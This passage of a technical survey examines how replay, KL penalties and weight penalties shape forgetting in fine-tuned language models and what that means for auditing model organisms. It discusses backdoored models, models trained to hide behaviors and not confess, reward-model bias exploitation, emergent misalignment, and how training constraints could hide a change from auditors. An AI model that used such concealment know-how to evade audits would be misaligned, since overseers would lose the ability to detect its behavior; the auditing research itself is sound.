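For InstructGPT, OpenAI set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.02 and the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ to 27.8. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports using eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode (one prompt and one response), over 256,000 episodes. With only four per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. OpenAI had also mixed 10 percent pretraining data into the supervised stage that produced the starting model, so even its plain PPO models, with $\gamma = 0$, started from a model trained with some replay.

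The table gives scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included several worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

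PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance when prompts contained no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. The pretraining term hardly changed how much human labelers liked the models' answers to customer prompts, so the model kept what it had learned on the fine-tuning task.

OpenAI also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed them. With $\gamma$ at zero, raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, did not, and the model earned much less reward. Penalizing divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model gave similar results.

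This comparison, often cited as a reason to prefer replay to a KL penalty, changes both the method and the data. The KL penalty applied to the model's answers to customer prompts, while the pretraining term applied to web text. OpenAI concluded that the pretraining distribution was critical. The experiment did not include a KL penalty on web text, which might have worked as well as replay.

The paper's bias tests show how well such a term can hide a change from an auditor. OpenAI gave the models pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a name or a pronoun, and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. The score is an entropy that runs from 0 bits, when all the probability is on one sentence, to 1 bit, when it is split evenly. On the CrowS-Pairs set, GPT-3 averaged 0.410 bits, the PPO model 0.326 and the PPO-ptx model 0.413. On the Winogender set, the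 averages were 0.735, 0.618 and 0.737. GPT-3 and PPO-ptx match almost as closely at the smaller model sizes.

An auditor who compared only these averages would have seen almost no difference between GPT-3 and a model whose answers labelers preferred to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. The averages differed more when the prompt asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion, with GPT-3 at 0.362 bits on CrowS-Pairs and the PPO-ptx model at 0.243. Bare sentences resemble the pretraining text that the added term covers, while instructions resemble the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Two models with equal averages may still answer differently, because they can be equally certain about different sentences.

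Replay can also undo side effects that a developer would like to keep. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of true answers with one prompt format rose from 44 percent for GPT-3 to 94 percent for the PPO model, but only to 61 percent for the PPO-ptx model.

### How small a share of replay is enough

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay is needed to prevent forgetting. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and mathematics problems. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of fine-tuning text and the share of pretraining text mixed into it, from 0 to 5 percent. A share of 1 percent largely prevented forgetting and had almost no effect on how well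 the models learned the new text.

They summarized the runs in a formula for the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{old}}^{0} + \frac{A\,D^{b}}{\big((1+Bw)\,N\big)^{a}} + E$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $w$ is the share of pretraining text, as in the replay formula. The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning text and decreases with model size. Replay reduces forgetting as much as enlarging the model by a factor of $1+Bw$ would.

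The benefit depends on how unusual the new text is. For mathematics problems, which are very different from web pages, $B$ is about 9,100 and $a$ is 0.74, so 1 percent replay divides the middle term by about 28. For Wikipedia articles, $B$ is 287 and $a$ is 0.53, so 1 percent replay only halves it. Narrow synthetic documents about false baking tips probably fall somewhere between the two, since they present unusual content in an ordinary style.

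The constant $E$ is about 0.05 for every kind of text, and replay does not reduce it. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with very small steps that bring the model to a good set of weights, and the larger steps of fine-tuning move it away from them, even if all the data is pretraining text. An auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with the original would therefore find some difference that contains no information about the new subject.

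One percent is far less than auditing researchers have used. In the cake experiment, web text made up as much as two thirds of the data. But 1 percent may not be enough to hide a behavior, because a model can return to nearly its old average loss on broad text while still leaning slightly toward its new subject. In the earlier example, a leakage of 0.01 nats per answer was enough to give a model away, but nobody would notice a shift that small in these losses.

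### Replay and KL penalties on the same text

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, made the comparison that OpenAI's experiment lacked, with both constraints on the same text. They also show that the two are closely related. Suppose the replay text $x$ comes from the original model $\pi_0$ itself. The average replay loss of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is then

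$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\,\pi_\theta) + H(\pi_0)$$

where $H(\pi_0)$ is the entropy of the original model, which training cannot change. Minimizing the replay loss on such text is therefore the same, on average, as minimizing a KL penalty. In practice the penalty gives a steadier signal, because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, while replay uses only the one token that happens to come next. (Like the divergence that EWC approximates, this one is averaged over the original model's text.)

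In one experiment, researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematics. A KL penalty on web text led to the least forgetting, and replaying the same text was almost as effective. Text the model generated itself worked as well as real pretraining text.

Marek and colleagues found a much wider gap when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, to write Verilog, a hardware description language. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they substituted data from another model, OLMo 3. With this data, the KL penalty almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three general-knowledge benchmarks, but replay caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no constraint. They suggest that replay forced the model to learn an unfamiliar distribution, while the KL penalty only penalized changes to its existing predictions.

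Experiments on auditing often resemble this second case. Minder and colleagues mixed C4 into the training of chat models whose pretraining data they did not have. Most of these models have probably seen similar text, but adding C4 still trains them further, so some of the change that an auditor finds in a mixed model could come from C4. A control model trained on C4 alone would help to separate the effects of C4 from those of the fine-tuning data.

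Marek and colleagues also found a limit to both constraints. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, had so little spare capacity that it could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English. With a strong KL penalty, such models never reached the target loss on the new text. Larger models, and models with less pretraining, could learn Spanish with little forgetting. If leakage follows the same pattern, a developer could remove it from a large model without weakening the new behavior much, but would face a trade-off between the two in a small one. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, far smaller than any model people audit in practice.

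Replay can strengthen what a model learns from the new data as well as weaken it. Marek and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kotha and Liang in which replay helped models learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning data, and Bethune and colleagues saw a similar but small benefit when fine-tuning text was scarce. A model organism trained with replay may therefore show the trained behavior more or less strongly than one trained without it.

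### Predicting forgetting from divergence

*RL's Razor* looks for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. In its main experiment, the researchers took a small image network that could recognize digits and items of clothing, and fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. They accepted any even label for an even digit, so many different answer patterns solve the task perfectly, and some are much closer to the original network's answers than others. They measured forgetting on the clothing images.

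KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting for both supervised and reinforcement learning. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the figure was 71 percent. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to the original. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

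Changes inside the network predicted forgetting much less well. The size of the weight changes, scaled by Fisher information much as in EWC's penalty, explained 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, and changes in activations explained 52 to 55 percent. Two networks that have forgotten equally little can therefore differ a lot in how far their activations have moved. A model with perfect scores on old benchmarks could store its new behavior in one layer or spread it over all of them, so retention of old abilities does not show how the new behavior is stored.

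Other researchers dispute how general the link between divergence and forgetting is. *Retaining by Doing* found the looser correlation mentioned earlier. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the link on two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, models that diverged more also forgot more. On a set of biomedical questions, the relation was often reversed. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the link.

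### On-policy training and the KL term

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* tested whether the KL penalty in its objective is the reason, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks (following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles) and tested it on the other two, and on mathematics problems and two safety datasets.

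Supervised training on answers from a larger model lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average score on the other tests by 28 to 39 percentage points, depending on the task. Reinforcement learning lowered it by at most 3.4 points. Without the KL penalty, most models showed about the same balance of learning and forgetting. The exception was Llama trained to follow instructions.

They credit on-policy data instead, meaning answers the model has just produced itself. Supervised training caused far less forgetting when they generated new answers from the current model before each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, by the original model, did not have this benefit. *RL's Razor* supports this explanation, since it also used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

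*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the argument. In a simplified model with one cluster of old answers and one of new answers, if the clusters are far apart, reinforcement learning puts almost no pressure on the old one. The proof assumes that the training target already contains the old answers in the right proportion, which is the property a developer would most like to guarantee.

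On-policy data is not enough to prevent forgetting. OpenAI's PPO models learned from their own answers with a KL penalty and still lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2. One difference is that OpenAI's reward came from a model of human preferences, while *Retaining by Doing* rewarded answers that a program could check. *Retaining by Doing* also found in a simulation that reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the target is far from anything the model currently does.

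Most model organisms are trained off-policy. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another model writes the documents, and their content is something the original model would rarely say. Forgetting is worst in this kind of training, so these organisms may leak more than models that acquire a behavior through reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty to supervised training could therefore affect an audit a great deal, while removing one from reinforcement learning may have little effect.

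### Weight penalties on large language models

An auditor is much more likely to encounter a model trained with replay or a KL penalty than one trained with EWC. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) describes replay as ubiquitous and the KL penalty as standard practice, although the penalty roughly doubles computation and memory because the original model must run alongside the new one. The developers of Jupiter-N, a fine-tuned version of the open model Nemotron 3 Super, mixed in some of Nemotron's original training data and text that Nemotron had generated. Their *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists misalignment, compromised safety and the loss of general skills among the possible effects of forgetting. EWC is less practical at this scale because, as *MSSR* (2026) points out, it needs a reliable importance estimate for each of billions of weights.

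*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) applies replay and EWC to the same language models, using the same collection of web text for both. In replay, this text makes up 10 to 30 percent of the training tokens, while EWC uses 100 batches of it only to estimate which weights matter. If fine-tuning starts to change the model's predictions on web pages, the next replay batch will push them back. EWC relies only on its initial estimate, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise test showed that such estimates miss some important changes.

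The text used to estimate each weight's importance also determines what EWC protects. In continual learning, these estimates usually come from the previous task, so the penalty may do little to preserve the model's behavior on random web pages.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) compares EWC with several newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it learns a series of tasks. EWC raised the retention score from 0.92 without protection to 0.973. But the model learned new tasks less well with EWC than with any other method, and its overall score rose by only 0.008. A behavior trained into a model organism with EWC may likewise be weaker than in an unconstrained model.

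## Where fine-tuning changes a network

Some researchers compare a network's activations and weights before and after training to see where it stores a new behavior. In small image classifiers, replay and EWC produced different internal arrangements. In one comparison of language models trained with and without a KL penalty, the penalty had almost no effect on how many weights changed. None of the language-model studies below varied the amount of replay.

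### Comparing activations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks, or two versions of one network, represent the same inputs. Put one layer's activations into a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, then subtract each column's average. If $X$ is the table before fine-tuning and $Y$ the table after it,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

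where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables match after a rotation and an overall rescaling, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

*RL's Razor* used a measure related to CKA to compare language models before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through each model and checked whether paragraphs with similar activations before fine-tuning still had similar activations afterward. Models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty had a similarity of 0.94 to the original, compared with 0.56 for models trained on supervised examples, although both did about equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep activations on unrelated text close to the original's without an explicit constraint.

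A CKA score near 1 doesn't rule out a readable trace, however. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same faint baking pattern to the activations of every text. CKA subtracts the column averages, which removes the pattern, so the score is exactly 1. The activation difference lens would detect the pattern because it averages the change over random texts. CKA also depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and a behavior that appears on one input in 10,000 hardly affects it.

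### Replay and EWC in image classifiers

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) made the closest comparison of what replay and EWC do inside a network. They trained image classifiers on one task and then on another. In one version, the first task was to recognize airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to recognize dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Other versions used larger image collections or photographs of faces. They tested three common network designs.

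Without any protection, the layers near the input barely changed during the second task, and freezing them reduced accuracy on that task only slightly. The layers near the output changed most. In a 2020 preprint of the same work, Ramasesh and colleagues reset those late layers to their old weights after the second task, and accuracy on the first task rose considerably.

To see whether the two tasks shared the same directions, they took the $k$ directions along which each task's activations vary most and computed

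$$\mathrm{SubspaceSim}_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert V_k^{\top}U_k\rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $V_k$ and $U_k$ are the directions for the two sets of activations. The result is 1 if both sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. After unprotected training, the late-layer activations for first-task images overlapped more with the second task's subspace than with their own former subspace. The network had started to represent old images in the directions it used for new ones.

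Replay and EWC both kept the late layers closer to their earlier state, even at low strengths. The late-layer subspaces for old and new images overlapped less with replay, but EWC kept the overlap high, so the network handled the new images largely with features it already used for the old ones. Synaptic intelligence, another penalty on weight changes, gave the same result as EWC.

In Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments with replay, the subspaces for new images and retained old ones moved apart but still had most of their directions in common. The charts for replay shares of 10 and 15 percent plot the overlap on a scale from 0.7 to 1, so Ramasesh and colleagues overstate the effect when they call the subspaces orthogonal.

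Separate directions can reduce leakage, as a simplified model in the preprint shows. Suppose second-task training changes only a network's last layer. One training step then changes the output on an old input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x'$ runs over the new training examples, and the last factor is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on $x'$. $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much the features of the two inputs overlap. If a web page shares no features with the cake documents, training on cakes cannot change the output for that page.

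By this reasoning, less of a new behavior would show up on unrelated text after replay than after EWC. But the experiments used small image networks trained from scratch on two complete tasks, whereas a hidden behavior in a language model may be a rare exception within a task the model already performs. The experiments also replayed the first task's original training images rather than a substitute such as C4, and they did not test a KL penalty.

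Replay separated the two tasks' subspaces only in the late layers and made them more similar in the early and middle layers. The activation difference lens uses activations from the middle layers, so these results don't explain why adding web text weakens the trace of baking there.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

A simpler measurement is the share of weights that changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 percent. When they repeated DPO training and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model, with 94 percent of its weights identical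 to those from full training.

The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly every layer and weight matrix, so this is not clear evidence of a localized behavior. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead found most of the changes in the intermediate layers of models with 7 billion parameters, so the pattern may vary between models. In either case, millions or even billions of weights change. The weight differences that Mukherjee and colleagues examined also had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, so they used nearly every direction available to each matrix.

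In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the KL penalty had little effect on sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. After reinforcement learning, 69.8 percent of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. The training data had a much larger effect. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 91 percent of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left about 7 percent unchanged.

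Later work changed how to interpret all these figures. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant decimal digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.5, that is about 0.002. Reinforcement learning usually takes smaller steps than supervised training, so rounding hides many more of its changes.

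*RL's Razor* repeated its training in the more precise float32 format. The models performed just as well, but the sparsity disappeared. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also removed most of it by raising the learning rate. They criticized the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues had used to decide whether a weight had changed. For a weight near 0.001, the smallest possible change in bfloat16 is below that tolerance and doesn't count. With a tolerance that scales with each weight, they found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised training. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but the exact percentages depend heavily on rounding.

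Zhu and colleagues also found a more lasting pattern in where the visible changes occur. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on average, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they rearranged the weights in chosen layers without changing what the network computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. The pretrained model therefore partly determines which weights change. An auditor who sees that a model's attention weights have changed in a familiar striped pattern learns little from this about what the model was trained to do.

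Common reinforcement learning algorithms cap how much each step can change the probabilities of answers, which helps explain why removing the KL penalty had so little effect. Zhu and colleagues show that this cap limits the divergence per step even when the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, is zero. Supervised training has no comparable cap, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test a KL penalty there.

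### Rank and stable rank

A weight difference $\Delta W$ can change almost every weight and still depend mainly on one direction. Singular value decomposition makes this visible by writing the matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$, writes to one output direction $u_i$, and has a strength $\sigma_i$, called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, however small. Stable rank takes their sizes into account:

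$$\mathrm{srank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

with $\sigma_1$ the largest. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03. If all four values are equal, the stable rank is 4. An update can therefore have nearly full rank, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, and still have a low stable rank.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured several of these properties on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. They compared on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides the model being trained through its own answers token by token, with supervised training and reinforcement learning. The angles in the table show how far the original matrix's strongest directions turned in one representative layer. The last column gives the approximate relative change in the singular values of the weights themselves.

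| Training method | Weights unchanged | Rotation | Change in singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.1% | more than 10° | $10^{-3}$ |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | about 1° | $10^{-4}$ |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.2% | less than 0.5° | $10^{-5}$ |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because supervised training started from the pretrained model and the other two methods started from the model it produced. Even so, it shows that the size of an update is distinct from how concentrated it is. Distillation moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did, but their updates had a similar stable rank. When Shen and colleagues restricted training to 16 directions per matrix, distillation worked as well as before, while supervised training became much worse.

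### Reading a behavior from the weight difference

If a new behavior dominates the leading directions, an auditor can look for it there without knowing the trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two weight matrices per layer and recorded how closely a model's activations align with them on ordinary conversations. Their monitor flags new inputs whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. On models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a secret phrase appears, it caught 56 to 100 percent of the triggered responses, with a false-alarm rate below about 1 percent on ordinary inputs.

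The monitor raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so it won't alert an auditor who never sends it. But the directions can also suggest what a model was trained for. Zhong and Raghunathan used them to find signs that popular chat models had been trained on marketing strategies and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed several such findings for OLMo, whose training data is public.

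On one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii removed the weaker directions from weight differences in three models fine-tuned for classification. The models then relied less on misleading shortcuts in the data and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The weak directions had contained some of the unwanted behavior, so an auditor who looked only at the strong ones would have missed that part.

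*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) goes further and keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix. The researchers tested this on the 56 *AuditBench* models, using a procedure described more fully in *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained these models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small adapter of fixed rank for each matrix. The researchers reduced each adapter to rank 1, added it back to the original model, and asked the resulting model 15 questions that invited it to reveal unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviors, and the audit succeeded if one of them was correct.

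The method succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of the models trained on synthetic documents, but on only 18 to 38 percent of those trained on example conversations. The researchers suggest that the strongest direction contains the hidden behavior and the weaker ones contain the later training against confessing. Cutting the weaker directions from the adapter would then remove the secrecy and leave the behavior. They have not verified this, and they note that there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to separate the two so neatly.

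The adapters trained on documents had lower stable ranks, mostly between 1 and 2. But those models had also confessed more often before the secrecy training, 59 percent of the time compared with 10.5 percent for the models trained on conversations, and their documents had described the behavior in words. If cutting the adapter only undoes the secrecy training, this difference in confession rates alone could explain much of the gap in results.

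The researchers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 known biases in reward models, such as a preference for variable names in camelCase. Its adapter had much higher stable ranks. With one direction per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases, and with two or three directions it identified three of them. An auditor who doesn't know how many behaviors a model has would therefore need to try several cutoffs.

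### Dictionaries shared by two models

A crosscoder looks for changes in activations instead of weights. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder, trained on two models at once. For each input, it computes one short list of active features, $z$, from both models' activations, and then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate matrix:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{orig}} = W_{\text{orig}}\,z, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{ft}} = W_{\text{ft}}\,z$$

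If a feature's columns in the two matrices are about the same length, the models share the feature. If its column is long for the fine-tuned model and short for the original, the feature probably comes from fine-tuning.

Standard crosscoders often miss narrow changes. They learn to reconstruct activations accurately with few features, and a pattern that appears only in occasional baking answers hardly improves the average reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

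$$L_{\Delta} = \big\lVert (x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{orig}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{orig}})\,z_{\Delta} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_{\Delta}$ contains only the features reserved for changes, which make up 80 percent of the dictionary. The crosscoder therefore cannot use shared features to explain the difference. The training text also included both models' responses to general prompts, to bring out differences that are rare in ordinary text.

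Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten model organisms, including the false baking facts model, one that hides the word "gold" in a guessing game, and several that give dangerous advice. For each organism, they took the three features that differed most between the models and checked whether adding or subtracting each feature changed the model's behavior, and whether the texts that activated it most were about the right subject. In every organism, at least one feature passed. One older crosscoder design succeeded on six organisms, and another on four.

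In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, one feature accounted for most of the effect. The feature was a direction found by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. Adding it to the original model's activations made that model agree that professional bakers preheat to 450°F, a false claim it normally rejects. The results were weaker for a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Steering on unrelated questions had little consistent effect and sometimes led to mentions of other animals.

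The ten successes are weaker evidence than ten blind audits would be, because the researchers knew which behavior to look for when they validated each feature. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 had to infer the training objective from a feature's top texts and two steered answers. The scores were about as good as those of the activation difference lens on false facts and dangerous advice, but worse on the cat preference. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the organism's fine-tuning data. An auditor normally lacks this data, but leaving it out did not substantially change the results.

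To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model and found no features specific to either, which shows that the method doesn't produce differences when none exist. A harder check would compare the original with a model trained on accurate recipes. Neither the crosscoder experiments nor the weight-truncation tests varied replay or a KL penalty while training the model organisms.

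### Whether concentrated changes are easier to audit

These results might suggest that concentrated changes are easier to audit than distributed ones, and some evidence supports this. Zhong and Raghunathan found their monitor more reliable on models trained with LoRA, which limits the weight differences to a few directions, than on fully fine-tuned models. The truncation method also worked best on adapters with low stable ranks, and it failed on the adapter with 52 biases until it kept more directions.

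But a concentrated update helps an auditor only if the tool examines the part that contains the behavior. Mixed training data could put the behavior elsewhere. If a model were trained on two passages of web text for every cake document, the strongest direction in the update might reflect the web text, with baking in a much weaker one. A rank-1 audit would then detect the web text instead of the baking, even though the update was still concentrated.

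A constraint could also reduce leakage while making an update less concentrated. Suppose unconstrained training gives a weight difference with singular values 10, 1 and 1, and the strongest direction also affects answers to unrelated prompts. A penalty might shrink the largest value to 2 and leave the others alone. The stable rank would rise from 1.02 to 1.5, but the update would affect unrelated prompts less. If the penalty instead shrank only the two smaller values, the stable rank would fall.

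An auditor also does not always need to find the concentrated part. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also tests adversarial decoding, a black-box method that compares two models' scores for each possible next token and amplifies the differences. This brings up words that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the reference model does but would rarely produce in normal use. The method performed as well as truncating the weights, without using the weights. It also worked when a safety-prompted model replaced the original model as the reference.

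## Whether constraints keep a behavior within its intended context

A new behavior can spread across inputs as well as across weights. Researchers have studied this most closely in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case from 2025, in which Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

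When the training prompts explained that the insecure code was for teaching, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared from ordinary tests. This suggests that the model learns more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one explanation, the inference account, in which the bad examples are evidence about what kind of author the model is imitating. On this account, the model uses its representation of the author on every subject, so a change to that representation affects its behavior on all of them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

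Breadth matters to an auditor because a broadly misaligned model gives bad answers to ordinary questions. If the model misbehaves only in a particular context, such as when it writes code, the auditor has to test it in that context to see the behavior.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning its narrow task. Measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so figures from different experiments are hard to compare.

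### KL penalties and mixed data compared

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026; first released August 2025) tested several ways to stop misalignment from spreading beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about a single subject, which was code, law, medicine or security. They then gave each model 24 general prompts and 30 unseen questions from its own subject. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

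The KL penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, applies to the harmful fine-tuning examples themselves. LDIFS, a feature-space penalty, penalizes the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at every fifth layer. Interleaving, a form of replay, adds harmless chat examples, here equal to 5 percent of the fine-tuning data. A refined version selects chat examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and it leaves out refusals.

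With persona vectors, the developer instead finds a direction in the activations that separates "evil" answers from helpful ones, and adds it to the activations during training. Because the added vector already shifts the activations that way, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce the same shift. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the smaller model, first on general prompts and then on its own subject.

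| Training | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona vectors | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Interleaving, random | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
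| Interleaving, selected | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the judge is imprecise on code, where it marked 14.6 percent of answers as misaligned even from a model trained on secure code. The overall pattern is still clear. Interleaving removed most of the misbehavior on general prompts but very little on the subject the model was fine-tuned on, so the behavior became context-bound. The KL penalty also reduced misbehavior on general prompts, but it removed between a third and two thirds of the harmful answers on the fine-tuning subject as well.

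LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength Kaczér and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty may have been too weak.

A KL penalty can reduce misaligned answers proportionally more on general prompts than on questions about the model's own subject. For the medical model, a $\lambda$ of 0.03 halved the rate on general prompts, from 19.8 to 10.3 percent, but left the rate on medical questions at 52.5 percent. At 0.3, the rates were zero on general prompts and 6.6 percent on medical questions. For the legal model, the two rates fell more nearly together, so the penalty mostly weakened the behavior in both contexts.

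This result partly contradicts the expectation that a penalty on narrow examples would mainly restrain the narrow behavior. A likely reason is that the training loss offsets the penalty on the subject of the training examples by continuing to push the model toward harmful answers there. The loss applies no such pressure on other subjects, where the misbehavior is only a side effect of the update.

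*Selective Generalization* applies the KL penalty to separate examples of aligned behavior, which is closer to the broad penalty in the theoretical argument. This simple method outperformed more sophisticated ones. Adding aligned examples to the training data was not enough to prevent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues had more success with added data, perhaps because the data or tests differed.

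### The cost of a KL penalty

A developer may want the model to learn something that the original model would never do. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. In one version, plus and times trade places, so $4 + 2$ equals 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30 to 38 percent of the problems with changed operators. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1 percent, the same as before training. On problems with the usual operators, the model scored 48 percent with the penalty and 37 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

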